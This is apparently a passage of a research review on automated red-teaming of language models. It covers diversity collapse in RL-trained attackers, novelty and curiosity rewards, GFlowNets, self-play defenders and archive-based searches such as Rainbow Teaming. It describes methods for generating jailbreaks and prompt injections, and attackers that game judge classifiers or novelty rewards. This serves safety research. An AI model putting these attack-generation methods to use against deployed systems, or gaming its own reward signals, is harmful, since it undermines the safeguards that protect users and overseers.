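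Large updates do not explain the result either. In the run with the halved learning rate, the first 19 updates were all small, and the run still lost about 30% of its diversity. Its higher final ADR mostly reflects slower learning. When Tava compared the runs at points where 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, mean ADR was 0.75 with the halved rate, 0.93 with the ordinary rate and 0.68 with the frozen defender. Each mean comes from at most four checkpoints, but they give no sign that smaller updates preserve more diversity at the same success rate. The draw of 512 attacks had no visible effect on diversity, with a ratio between 0.98 and 1.01 for the attacks drawn relative to the full set.

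The two remaining candidates concern success. In all 72 attacker updates of the earlier runs, the successful attacks were closer together than the full pool of valid attacks on the same behaviours. In the new runs, the mean distance between successful attacks was 70% to 93% of that in the pool, starting with the first update. The small number of successes does not explain this gap, because a small random sample would, on average, be as spread out as the pool. Successful attacks are less varied because some kinds of attack work more often, so those kinds make up a larger share once the failures are removed.

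A made-up example shows how quickly the narrowing could build up. Suppose half the pool uses approach A and half uses B, and A works twice as often. Two thirds of the successes then use A. If the next batch copied that mix, four fifths of its successes would use A, and after ten batches A would outnumber B by about a thousand to one. A real update copies the mix only partially, so the process is slower and less regular.

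Tava found a persistent advantage of this kind. It matched each new attack to the most similar attack on the same behaviour in the previous batch. Over updates 2 to 12, new attacks whose match had succeeded had a success rate 13 to 14 percentage points higher than the rest in all three runs, or roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as high. Over the later updates the gap was 10 to 14 points. The gap was about as large straight after a defender update as between updates, so the defender's training was not blocking the attacks that had just worked.

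In the last four updates, a single four-word opening began 83% to 88% of the training attacks in the co-trained run and 80% to 92% in the frozen run. Over the last six updates, attacks that opened differently still succeeded 52% of the time in the co-trained run and 47% in the frozen run, compared with 62% and 60% for attacks with the common opening. This is diversity collapse in the strict sense, because the attacker nearly abandoned approaches that worked about half the time for one that worked 10 to 13 percentage points more often.

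The advantages in the co-trained run changed much as the GRPO arithmetic suggests. Between updates 9 and 14, attacks with the common opening had a positive average advantage, so the reward promoted that pattern. From update 17, their average was near zero and the other attacks averaged −0.12 to −0.18, so the reward penalized departures from the pattern.

Tava traces the narrowing to the step between the judge's score and the attacker's next batch, but presents this as an association. The study never changed the reward or measured whether an update made particular successful attacks more likely. If reinforcement drives the narrowing, a family of attacks over-represented among the successes should grow in the next batch, but this prediction was poorly supported. The correlation between over-representation and growth was 0.30 to 0.65 in the new runs and −0.01 to 0.15 in the three earlier ones.

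The success advantage might also reflect bias in the judge, since a single classifier decided every success and no human checked its decisions. Each condition had only one run, and both models are small by late-2026 standards. Tava planned only the ADR readings up to update 12 in advance, so the rest of the analysis, including everything about successful attacks and openings, is exploratory.

### Whether a changing defender keeps the attacker varied

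In an earlier experiment, by contrast, an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a narrower range of tactics than one trained in self-play. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to rewrite requests as attacks and then answer them, so that both sides improved together. They compared it with an attacker trained against a fixed defender, using another language model to sort the attacks into 35 tactics. The attacker with the fixed defender used one tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. The effective number of tactics, which gives little weight to rarely used ones, was 1.9 with the fixed defender and 4.6 in self-play. With the fixed defender, the attacker also became markedly less faithful to the requests it had to rewrite, so some objective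 drift accompanied the loss of diversity.

The strength of the defence may account for much of the difference, because a favourite attack loses its reward only if the defender learns to stop it. Tava's defender mostly did not. Each of its updates took only about 12 optimizer steps, and at the end of the run attacks succeeded against it 57% to 65% of the time, about as often as against the frozen defender. In Liu and colleagues' self-play, the attacker's success declined as the defender improved.

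Training against a strong defender that keeps learning is not enough to keep attacks diverse. Liu and colleagues also ran self-play with an attacker that wrote no private reasoning before each attack, and its attacks were the least diverse of all. OpenAI similarly reports that early in GPT-Red's development, self-play against one defender often left the attacker stuck on a narrow class of strategies, and that attackers trained without a learning defender were also more prone to collapse.

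OpenAI's solution was to train against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single attack beat them all. In one demonstration, an early version of the attacker faced nine frozen defenders, and attacks it had found against one did not always work on the other eight. This is the only evidence here from a frontier developer. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent production models. But OpenAI describes the collapse and the improvement without measuring diversity for either in its published results, so the size of the effect cannot be compared with the results from small models.

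### What the measures of diversity pick up

How much an attacker narrows depends heavily on the measure. In Tava's follow-up, the mean embedding distance between attacks on the same behaviour fell by about half in the co-trained and frozen runs, from 0.211 to 0.109 and 0.108 respectively. Over the same updates, a measure of shared three-word sequences, where 1 means that two attacks have none in common, stayed within about 4% of its starting value of 0.95.

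The word measure could barely register a change. Two 50-word attacks that share only their first four words have 2 three-word sequences in common out of about 94, which gives a distance of 0.98. An attacker could therefore begin nearly every attack the same way and still score as almost perfectly varied. A similar measure fell steeply in the 2022 experiment by Perez and colleagues because that attacker wrote short questions and repeated words. Word measures can therefore detect a crude collapse but miss one in longer, more fluent attacks.

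Embedding distance has a different weakness: it depends on attack length. Tava found that even before training, pairs of long attacks were closer together (about 0.20 apart on average) than pairs of short ones (about 0.25). Attacks then grew longer during training, so ADR would have fallen somewhat even if the strategies had stayed the same. Comparing only attacks of similar length raised the final ADR of the three original runs from 0.61–0.63 to 0.68–0.72. In the follow-up, it raised the co-trained run from 0.552 to 0.68, the run with a frozen defender from 0.519 to 0.57, and the run at half the learning rate from 0.705 to 0.84. Length explains roughly half of the fall in the half-rate run and much less in the frozen-defender run. These adjustments are rough because most late attacks are in the longest group, which leaves few shorter ones to compare.

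Tava's software assigned each successful attack to one of seven families. Across the original three runs combined, one family grew from none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes to 63% of the 5,616 successes in the last three updates. That family made up 79% of the final successes in the first run, but in the third run the largest family made up only 32% and three others had substantial shares. These two runs had nearly identical ADRs, at 0.64 and 0.62.

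In one of those runs, the mix of families even became more balanced while attacks within a family grew more alike, with the average distance between them falling from 0.208 to 0.130. Two measures of diversity can also differ widely on the same attacks. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse by embedding distance than attacks from training against a fixed defender, but their effective number of tactics was more than twice as high.

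An ADR of 0.62 therefore means that attacks on the same behaviour have moved closer together according to one embedding model, not that 38% of an attacker's strategies have disappeared. Tava's family labels come from that same model, so they are not an independent check. The growth of the common opening is better corroboration because measuring it requires no embedding.

### How narrow attacks affect the defender

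Collapse in the attacker should leave developers with a weaker defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their defender, a seven-billion-parameter model, on four standard collections of attacks. After training against the 14-billion-parameter attacker, the attack success rate fell from 23.7% to 1.7% on WildGuardTest and from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench. It fell only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN, a collection of attacks that people had shared online and that looked little like the attacker's own. On WildJailbreak it fell a long way, from 85.9%, but 21.2% of attacks still succeeded.

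AdvGame, another method that trains attacker and defender together, brought the same starting model down to 10.3% on DAN and 8.5% on WildJailbreak, so the defender could have learned more than it did. The researchers suggest that it was trained against too few kinds of attack. They did not train a second defender on a more varied set to test this, and the two methods differ in many other ways.

*PIPETTE* compares defenders trained on attacks from RL-Hammer and PISmith, two attackers that hide instructions in the emails, web pages and other data that an AI agent reads. Bullwinkel and colleagues modelled their adaptive entropy bonus on PISmith's. Against one small target, PISmith succeeded at least once in 69% of the training scenarios, while RL-Hammer did so in 33%. Yet the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded in 47.5% of test scenarios against the defender trained by reinforcement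 learning on PISmith's successful attacks, compared with 27.5% against the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

Training on PISmith's data produced the weaker defender in three of four such comparisons. But there were only 40 test scenarios, and two of those three differences amount to one or two scenarios. In the fourth comparison, PISmith's data did better by one scenario. The results are good evidence that a higher attack success rate does not guarantee better training data, but weak evidence that it makes the data worse.

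The same paper also looks for a reason in the attacks themselves, using a language model to extract the strategies from each attacker's successful attacks as they accumulated. These strategies were then scored from 0 to 1 on how well they accounted for a set of unfamiliar attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on one target and 0.35 on the other. PISmith's score stagnated or drifted down after the first two of nine intervals, although it ended with 7,132 successful attacks on the first target, compared with RL-Hammer's 4,282. Most of the additional successes apparently came from applying familiar strategies to new scenarios, which raises the attack success rate but gives the defender little new to learn from.

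## Experiments that pay the attacker for novelty

Tava traced the narrowing to the step between the judge's score and the attacker's next batch. A novelty reward changes that step by adding to the score of attempts that differ from earlier ones, so the attacker gradually scores less for repeating a successful attack.

### Curiosity as a reward

Researchers first used curiosity rewards in reinforcement learning to help programs that seldom receive any other reward. A program rewarded only for leaving a maze, for example, learns nothing until it happens to find the exit. A curiosity reward encourages it to keep exploring in the meantime by rewarding it most for entering new rooms and less for each repeat visit. In one common form, the nth visit to a room earns 1/√n, so the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1.

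Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, applied this idea to attackers. Two attacks are rarely identical word for word, so they replaced the count of visits with a measure of similarity to earlier attacks. When the attacker writes attack x and the target replies y, the attacker receives

r(y) − β log [p(x) / p₀(x)] − λ₁ log p(x) + λ₂ B₁(x) + λ₃ B₂(x).

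- The task reward, r(y), is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is toxic.
- The KL penalty, with weight β, discourages gibberish.
- The entropy bonus, with weight λ₁, pays more for texts that the attacker was unlikely to write.
- The first novelty reward, B₁, is the negative of the attack's Self-BLEU score against every earlier attack in the run. It falls when the attack reuses short word sequences (n-grams).
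- The second novelty reward, B₂, is the negative of the cosine similarity between the attack's embedding and those of all earlier attacks. It falls when the attack repeats an earlier meaning in new words.

Only the two novelty rewards depend on what the attacker has already written.

Suppose an attacker's reward for an attack is the attack's success rate minus half its average similarity to the past attacks in a history. The history starts with ten different attacks, and any two different attacks have a similarity of 0.2. Attack A works 90% of the time and attack B works 70% of the time.

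| Times A has been used | A's average similarity to the history | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

After eleven uses of A, B earns a higher reward. One use of B makes A the better choice again. If these were the only two attacks, the attacker would settle at about three uses of A for each use of B. A new attack would be worth adding if it worked more than 60% of the time. Without the novelty term, the attacker would always use A.

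The example also shows the risk of weighting similarity too heavily. If the weight were 2 instead of 0.5, repeating A endlessly would earn close to −1.1, while a new text that never worked would earn −0.4. The attacker would then do better writing new texts that fail than repeating A. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty weights need tuning and that the right values can depend on the model and the task.

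### Why random output is not coverage

Hong and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model that was already old and small (137 million parameters), to attack several targets. They compared their method with plain reinforcement learning and with a method from *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper and colleagues, 2023) that rewards the attacker for eliciting varied responses from the target.

When the task was to continue film reviews, all three methods drew toxic replies about equally often, but the curious attacker wrote the most diverse attacks in both wording and meaning. Against models trained to follow instructions, curiosity also raised the success rate. The researchers suggest that exploration helped more there because working attacks were harder to find. Rewarding varied replies produced a similar success rate but less varied attacks. An attacker can collect that reward by returning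 to old attacks that happen to draw different replies.

Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, increased diversity. But even at a temperature of 2.0, plain reinforcement learning produced less diverse attacks than the curious attacker did at 0.7. No setting of the KL penalty matched the curious attacker on both success and diversity. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased the diversity of meaning but had no effect on the diversity of wording.

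Randomness differs from coverage because it doesn't depend on what the attacker has already tried. An attacker that picks evenly among eight very different attacks has three bits of entropy in both its first batch and its thousandth, so it earns the same entropy bonus each time even though it still has only eight attacks. A novelty reward falls as those eight attacks accumulate in the history.

The method's most striking result is also its least well supported. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta model trained to avoid toxic replies, the curious attacker found 196 prompts that a classifier judged successful. The four examples in the paper are all innocuous questions. The chatbot's answers are muddled and in places demeaning, but one only denies that college football exists. The classifier gave that answer a 51% probability of being toxic. An attacker rewarded more for unfamiliar successes will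 also seek out unfamiliar classifier errors, so some of the 196 may be such errors.

### Success as a requirement

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, identify a flaw in judging each attack by its average similarity to the whole history. As the history grows, one more attack hardly changes the average. Suppose the history holds 10,000 attacks and an ordinary new attack has an average similarity of 0.2 to them. An attacker that found an outlier with a similarity of 0 could repeat it 2,500 times before its average similarity reached 0.2. Zhao and colleagues saw attackers exploit outliers in this way. They therefore compare each attack only with its 16 nearest neighbours in the history, so the outlier loses all its novelty after 16 repeats.

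DiveR-CT also replaces the goal of maximizing success with a threshold for the judge's average score, and it adjusts the weight on success during training. The weight rises while the average is below the threshold and falls once the average exceeds it. An attacker above the threshold therefore gains little from raising its score further and more from finding a new attack. The researchers argue that a red team has little reason to prefer an attack scored 0.96 to one scored 0.83, particularly when the score comes from an imperfect classifier.

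To compare methods fairly, they matched success rates. The table shows the results against a small GPT-2 chatbot, with higher numbers meaning more variety.

| | Attack success rate | Variety of wording (from Self-BLEU) | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.031 |
| Curiosity-driven | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.378 |
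| Curiosity-driven, lower weight on success | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.391 |

Curiosity accounted for most of the improvement over plain reinforcement learning. DiveR-CT improved on curiosity slightly in average distance and more in the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a collection effectively contains. At the high success rate, its Vendi score for meaning was about 45% higher than curiosity's (0.110 against 0.076).

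The two measures can even move in opposite directions. When Zhao and colleagues went back to rewarding the attacker for distance from the whole history, the rewarded measure, mean distance, rose from 0.391 to 0.411, while the variety of wording fell from 0.834 to 0.792.

The threshold also reduced exploitation of the judge. Zhao and colleagues rescored all the attacks with a second classifier that was not used in training. Attacks from plain reinforcement learning succeeded much less often on the second classifier than on the first. DiveR-CT had a higher success rate on the second classifier than other attackers that had scored similarly on the first.

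### Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, took a different approach. They trained the attacker as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each text with a probability proportional to its reward. If s(x) is the classifier's typical probability that replies to attack x are toxic, the reward is

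R(x) = s(x)^(1/β) × p₀(x)^(1/γ),

where the second factor favours natural language. For two equally natural attacks with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, a β of 1 makes the better one 1.5 times as frequent. A β of 0.1 makes it 58 times as frequent, and a β of 0.01 more than 10¹⁷ times.

With γ set to 1, this is the same optimum that a KL penalty gives when the reward is the logarithm of s(x), so a GFlowNet does not necessarily aim for a more varied mix of attacks. But it trains differently from REINFORCE, which makes successful attacks more likely however common they already are, unless a penalty restrains it. The GFlowNet's training loss compares an attack's current probability with its reward, so it makes an attack less likely if the attacker already writes it too often, even if the attack works. GFlowNet training also replays earlier attacks, so a rare success can keep influencing the attacker after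 it has dropped out of the current batch.

Lee and colleagues found it hard to balance success and variety, especially against targets with safety training. They added a second stage, in which they collected every first-stage attack that was successful and natural enough and trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them all equally. The second stage took about two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the first.

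The table shows attackers trained against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, with the same attacks then tried on ten other models.

| | Success on Gemma-2b-it | Success on the ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 0% on nine, 91% on one |
| Curiosity-driven | 0% | 0% on all |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 4% to 44% |
| GFlowNet with imitation stage | 85.2% | 23% to 77% |

REINFORCE had the highest success rate on the original target because it had found essentially one prompt, which was useless against most other models. The GFlowNet attacker's success rate on that target was 13 percentage points lower, but it found weaknesses that other models shared.

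The curiosity-driven attacker failed in the opposite way. Its attacks on Llama-2-7b-chat had an average embedding distance of 0.85, compared with 0.68 for the GFlowNet attacker with imitation, but none of them worked, while 63% of the GFlowNet attacker's did. Hong and colleagues had reported 196 successful curiosity-driven attacks on the same model, but they used a different classifier. Zhao and colleagues also saw the curiosity-driven attacker's success rate drop sharply against Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models when they kept its default weights. When successes are rare, a fixed novelty weight that suits an easy target can make the reward for novelty outweigh the reward for success.

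GFlowNets also have weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues object that Lee and colleagues' method relies on 3,003 known toxic prompts to get started, and so gives the attacker little incentive to look for kinds of attack unlike those. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, describe GFlowNets as notorious for unstable training and mode collapse, which the noisy rewards in red teaming make worse. One source of instability is the normalizing constant Z, which the attacker must estimate as it learns. Their version removes Z by comparing attacks in pairs. It also masks unreliable rewards and adds a term that stops the attacker from settling on gibberish. They report higher success and diversity than earlier methods.

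### How an attacker earns novelty without a new attack

The main objection to these rewards is that an attacker can earn them with superficial or irrelevant changes. *PIPETTE* cites an example from the developers of RL-Hammer. When they rewarded differences in wording or embeddings, the attacker changed the case of letters, reworded sentences or put irrelevant text at the front, but kept the same strategy. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) also trained a curiosity-driven attacker in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. Its attacks appeared fairly diverse by their measures, but they found them "fairly uniform to the human eye".

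A novelty reward that prevents diversity collapse can also cause objective drift by rewarding irrelevant changes. In the library example, a question about parking is more novel than another question about holiday opening hours, so the reward encourages the tester to leave its assigned subject unless the judge checks for relevance.

In *CoFiBreak*, changing an attack's strategy while keeping its goal lowered the average embedding similarity by only 0.07 to 0.13, while changing the goal and keeping the strategy lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37. An attacker that can choose its own goal can therefore gain far more novelty by changing what it asks for than by finding another way to ask.

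### Choosing the goals first

Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI removed that choice. Their system first has a language model produce thousands of varied goals, either from a few examples or by rewriting a collection of human attacks. It also writes a test for each goal, such as whether the reply urges the user to exercise daily. The attacker receives one goal at a time, and a language model applies the matching test to the target's reply. A general novelty reward encourages any kind of variety, but here the list of goals supplies the variety of subjects, and the attacker's task is to find different ways of achieving each goal.

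For each goal, the attacker makes a series of attempts and can see the earlier ones. From the second attempt on, its reward is higher the less the new attempt resembles the most similar earlier one. The comparison covers only style, because the system finds the directions in embedding space that the goals occupy and removes them from every attack's embedding. For example, two attacks with embeddings (0.9, 0.44, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.44), where the first number represents the goal, have a cosine similarity of about 0.8. With the first number removed, their similarity is 0.

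The attacker could still increase its diversity reward by adding arbitrary text, so the researchers penalized length. They then multiplied the rewards for success, style and length instead of adding them, so an attempt that is different but fails, or succeeds but copies the previous one, gets almost no reward.

Beutel and colleagues trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 to elicit unsafe replies from GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model in 2024. The last column of the table shows how often the reply met the attacker's own goal.

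| | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Unsafe reply of any kind | Own goal met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
| Curiosity-driven | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% | 1% |
| Goal-specific rewards | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% | 15% |
| With a reward for differing from past attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% | 3% |
| With that reward limited to style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% | 3% |

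By the usual measures, the method produced several times the diversity of plain reinforcement learning and still succeeded in most attempts, but the attackers mostly ignored their assigned goals. Rewarding difference raised diversity further, while the share of attacks that met their goal fell from 15% to 3%. Results varied considerably between training runs.

The design of the reward explains much of this. In this task, success was the average of two scores, one from a test specific to the goal and one from a general measure of unsafe content. An attack that drew an unsafe reply on the wrong subject scored 0 on the first and up to 1 on the second, for an average of up to 0.5. If the researchers had multiplied the two scores, the same attack would have scored 0.

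A second experiment supports this explanation. The attacker had to hide instructions in web pages or other outside data, and success was measured only by the goal's test. Attackers trained with goal-specific rewards met their goals in 32% to 42% of attempts, compared with 2% for an untrained attacker. Limiting the difference reward to style raised style diversity from 0.50 to 0.62 but lowered success from 42% to 35%. Giving the attacker a goal prevents it from earning rewards for novelty by changing the subject, but only if the reward depends on meeting that goal.

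### Novelty rewards defined on strategies

An attacker can still reword one strategy for each new goal it is given. After their entropy remedies failed to change the attacker's strategy, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggested in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that the diversity signal probably has to be based on strategy or meaning. Two methods from late 2026 use such a signal.

*CoFiBreak* has a language model label the strategies in each attack and gives higher rewards for those that are rare among the successful attacks on the same goal. The core of this reward is the negative logarithm of a strategy's share of those attacks. If six of eight successful attacks use one strategy and two use another, each attack with the common strategy receives 0.29 and each with the rare one 1.39. A second reward is for differences in content, measured after removing the goal from the embeddings. Attacks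 below a set level of effectiveness receive neither reward. The effectiveness score is multiplied by a score for how well the reply matches the assigned goal, so attacks that drift off the goal lose both rewards.

The researchers trained the attacker only against Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, and then tried its attacks on much stronger models. Against Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker succeeded at least once in ten attempts for 71% of the behaviours in a standard collection, compared with 24% for an attacker trained only for success. But against GPT-5-mini, it did worse than the one trained only for success on one collection (20% versus 27%) and better on another (35% versus 23%).

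Coverage improved more consistently. For the same number of successful attacks, *CoFiBreak* used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct strategies on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The strategy labels came from a separate list of 397, so the result does not simply reflect the categories rewarded in training. The most common strategy among successful attacks was the same on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but different on GPT-5-mini, so an attacker that relied on one strategy could have missed a main weakness.

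Removing the effectiveness requirement raised diversity from 0.26 to 0.32 but cut success on the first attempt from 66.7% to 41.3%. With the requirement in place, roughly doubling the normal diversity weight cut the share of behaviours with at least one success in five attempts from 93% to 73%. These tests covered only 30 behaviours.

*CoFiBreak* draws its strategy labels from a fixed list, so it cannot recognize a new kind of attack. *PIPETTE* instead builds its list, called a dictionary, from successful attacks. A language model describes how each one works, and an algorithm reduces these descriptions to a small set of recurring components. Another model then rates from 0 to 1 how fully the known components explain a new attack. A successful attack earns a novelty reward of 1 minus this rating, and a failed attack earns 0. Rewording an old attack should earn almost nothing, because the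 known components still explain it.

The system rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals and keeps the older components. If the dictionary were fixed, the attacker could keep earning reward for a single new strategy, and if it held only recent attacks, the attacker could cycle between old strategies. By the end of training, the strategies the system had collected scored about 0.60 on one target and 0.77 on the other for explaining unfamiliar attacks, two to three times RL-Hammer's scores. But the ratings come from a language model, and an attacker could in principle learn to write attacks that the model describes in unusual terms but that aren't really new.

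### Varied opponents in place of a novelty reward

Self-play can keep attacks varied without directly rewarding novelty. In Self-RedTeam, the self-play method of Liu and colleagues, the attacker also gets extra reward if a classifier puts its rewritten request in the same category as the original, harmful or harmless. This only loosely discourages the attacker from abandoning the original purpose, since it can turn a request for one harmful thing into a request for another and still get the reward. Against a fixed defender, only about 60% of rewritten requests kept their category.

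For GPT-Red, OpenAI relied on a range of defenders and environments for variety and on stricter automated checks for validity. The attacker may change only a designated part of the target's input, and an invalid attack receives a reward of zero, however effective or original it is. For harmful requests, the checks also reject attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask the target only for a superficial change, such as a translation.

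### Whether varied attacks train safer models

Several experiments have tested whether more varied attacks make better training data. Lee and colleagues trained copies of Gemma-2b-it to refuse 1,024 prompts from each attacker. The copy trained on prompts from the GFlowNet attacker with the imitation stage best resisted attacks from the other reinforcement learning methods, and none of the other copies could resist the GFlowNet attacks. But REINFORCE produced nearly identical prompts and the curiosity-driven attacker produced prompts that did not work, so the comparison cannot show how much variety helps when every attacker succeeds. Zhao and colleagues tested this more directly by using only successful attacks. Training on DiveR-CT's attacks produced a more robust chatbot than training on the curiosity-driven attacker's, and both sets of attacks worked better than those from plain reinforcement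 learning, though the chatbot was based on GPT-2.

Liu and colleagues' results are more mixed. Against a model with 14 billion parameters, 37% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded after self-play, compared with 51% after training on a fixed set of attacks. On DAN, about 10% succeeded after either kind of training. Self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks, yet its defender was nearly as robust as the one trained with reasoning. On WildJailbreak, 31% of attacks succeeded without reasoning and 27% with it; on HarmBench, the figures were 3% and 5%. The defender also lost its private reasoning in that version, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of variety, but the result does not suggest that variety was the main cause of the safety gains.

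The strongest defenders come from systems that changed several things at once. Between 0% and 10% of adaptive attacks succeeded against *PIPETTE*'s defenders on a standard test for agents, but *PIPETTE* also introduced a new defender training method. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6 in test scenarios not used in training. In a smaller controlled experiment, attackers that learned through self-play also trained a more robust defender than frozen attackers did. OpenAI did not train a comparable defender on equally strong but less varied attacks, so its results do not separate the effect of variety from that of strength.

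## Experiments that search with an archive of different attacks

Developers can also keep attacks varied by searching with an archive instead of training the attacker. The archive's entry rules can protect a rare attack directly, so developers don't have to balance a novelty reward against the reward for success.

### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

These methods come from evolutionary computation, in which a program repeatedly alters stored solutions and keeps the better ones. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued that always moving closer to the goal can lead a search into a dead end. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To get free, the wearer must first push both fingers further in, which looks like a step away from the goal.

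Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal. It rewards a solution for behaving differently from earlier ones, usually by its average distance from the k nearest stored behaviours. *NOVELEAT* writes this as

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μᵢ is the ith nearest behaviour to x. A maze robot that reaches an unvisited corner therefore scores well even if the exit is on the other side. In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, novelty search needed significantly fewer trials to produce a robot that solved the maze than a search guided by the objective. It also produced two-legged walkers that went further.

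A red team can't ignore its objective completely, because most unusual texts don't work as attacks. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, combined novelty with performance by making solutions compete only with others of the same kind. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, is the best-known form of quality-diversity search:

1. Choose a performance measure and a few descriptors, which are the features along which solutions should differ. Divide each descriptor into categories or ranges. Each combination is a cell in a grid.
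2. Generate some random solutions, score them and put each in its cell.
3. Pick a stored solution at random and alter a copy of it.
4. Measure the copy's descriptors, to find its cell, and its performance.
5. Store the copy if the cell is empty or if it beats the occupant. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out.

In a preliminary test on small neural networks, with 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more cells than random sampling, an ordinary evolutionary search or a form of novelty search. It also found the best single network. The ordinary search covered less of the grid than random sampling did, which is similar to diversity collapse in an attacker. Mouret and Clune attribute the low coverage to breeding from the best solutions found so far.

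### A three-by-three grid

Suppose the tester from the library example searches for questions to which the chatbot gives the wrong opening hours. One descriptor is the period that the question asks about and the other is the question's length. The score is the share of repeated attempts in which the answer is wrong. After the first few questions, the archive looks like this:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
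|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks | 0.1 | empty | 0.2 |
| Public holidays | 0.9 | 0.7 | empty |
| Summer | empty | 0.3 | empty |

The search picks the short holiday question, which scores 0.9, and rewords it. The new version is also a short holiday question but scores only 0.85, so the search discards it. A longer version scores 0.8 and replaces the medium-length holiday question. Next, the search changes the subject to summer. The new short question scores only 0.2, but its cell is empty, so the search keeps it. Later, the search picks this weak question and lengthens it, and the result scores 0.6.

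| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks | 0.1 | empty | 0.2 |
| Public holidays | 0.9 | 0.8 | empty |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If the search had kept the seven highest-scoring questions, variants of the holiday question could have taken all seven places. Instead, the discarded question with a score of 0.85 could not displace a summer question with a score of 0.2, because the two belonged to different cells. With seven occupied cells, the search also picks the best question only one time in seven to produce new ones, however well it scores. Training an attacker, by contrast, reinforces its common successes more often than its rare ones.

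In MAP-Elites, coverage means the share of fillable cells that contain something, whatever the scores. In the example, seven of the nine cells are full, but only three hold a question that fools the chatbot more than half the time. A red team needs to know how many cells contain a working attack, which coverage doesn't measure.

### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied quality-diversity search to attacks on language models. It stores prompts in a grid of 100 cells, one for each combination of ten categories of harm and ten styles of attack. In each iteration, the system picks a stored prompt at random and a different cell for the new version, favouring cells where the current prompt is weak. A language model called the mutator rewrites the prompt twice, once for the new category and once for the new style. The system discards results that share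 too much wording with the original prompt, which removed about 24% of rewrites.

The target then answers the new prompt. Another language model, the judge, compares this answer with the target's answer to the prompt already in the cell and picks the more harmful one. The judge repeats the comparison several times, with the answers in both orders, and the new prompt replaces the old one if its answer is picked in most of the comparisons.

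The comparison avoids a weakness of numerical scores. When the researchers used a classifier's probability as the score instead, the archive's scores soon reached the maximum of 1 and the archive almost stopped changing. That version did better on the classifier it had optimized against but worse when judged by GPT-4, apparently because it had learned to exploit the classifier's errors.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the stored prompts worked against small versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98% worked against two less resistant models. The search did worse if it wrote every prompt from scratch or altered prompts only within their own cells, so an attack from one category could be a useful starting point for another. Reusing earlier questions also helped in a test with trivia questions, where the search filled 97% of the cells with reuse and 90% without it.

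Samvelyan and colleagues also compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly refines an attack on one behaviour. Both methods used the same model to write prompts. According to one classifier, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 41 of 100 harmful behaviours and PAIR on 11. According to a different classifier, Rainbow Teaming still succeeded on more behaviours, but the totals fell to seven and one.

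*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) reports that Rainbow Teaming helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models, an early practical use of the method.

The grid alone did not keep the prompts varied. When the researchers removed the filter on wording, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU, which measures how similar the prompts are to each other, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The categories overlap, so nearly identical prompts could occupy many cells. An archive can therefore be full of attacks that usually succeed but have lost much of their variety.

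Part of the reason may be how prompts get their labels. MAP-Elites measures a new solution's descriptors before placing it. Rainbow Teaming places a prompt in the cell that the mutator was prompted to target, because a classifier might make mistakes. One of the two classifiers later checked the category of harm. It counted an attack as successful only if the answer fell into the category of the attack's cell, and it still counted 95% of the prompts against Llama 2, which is good evidence against objective drift. Neither measure of success checked whether a prompt used the style in its label.

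### Several prompts per cell

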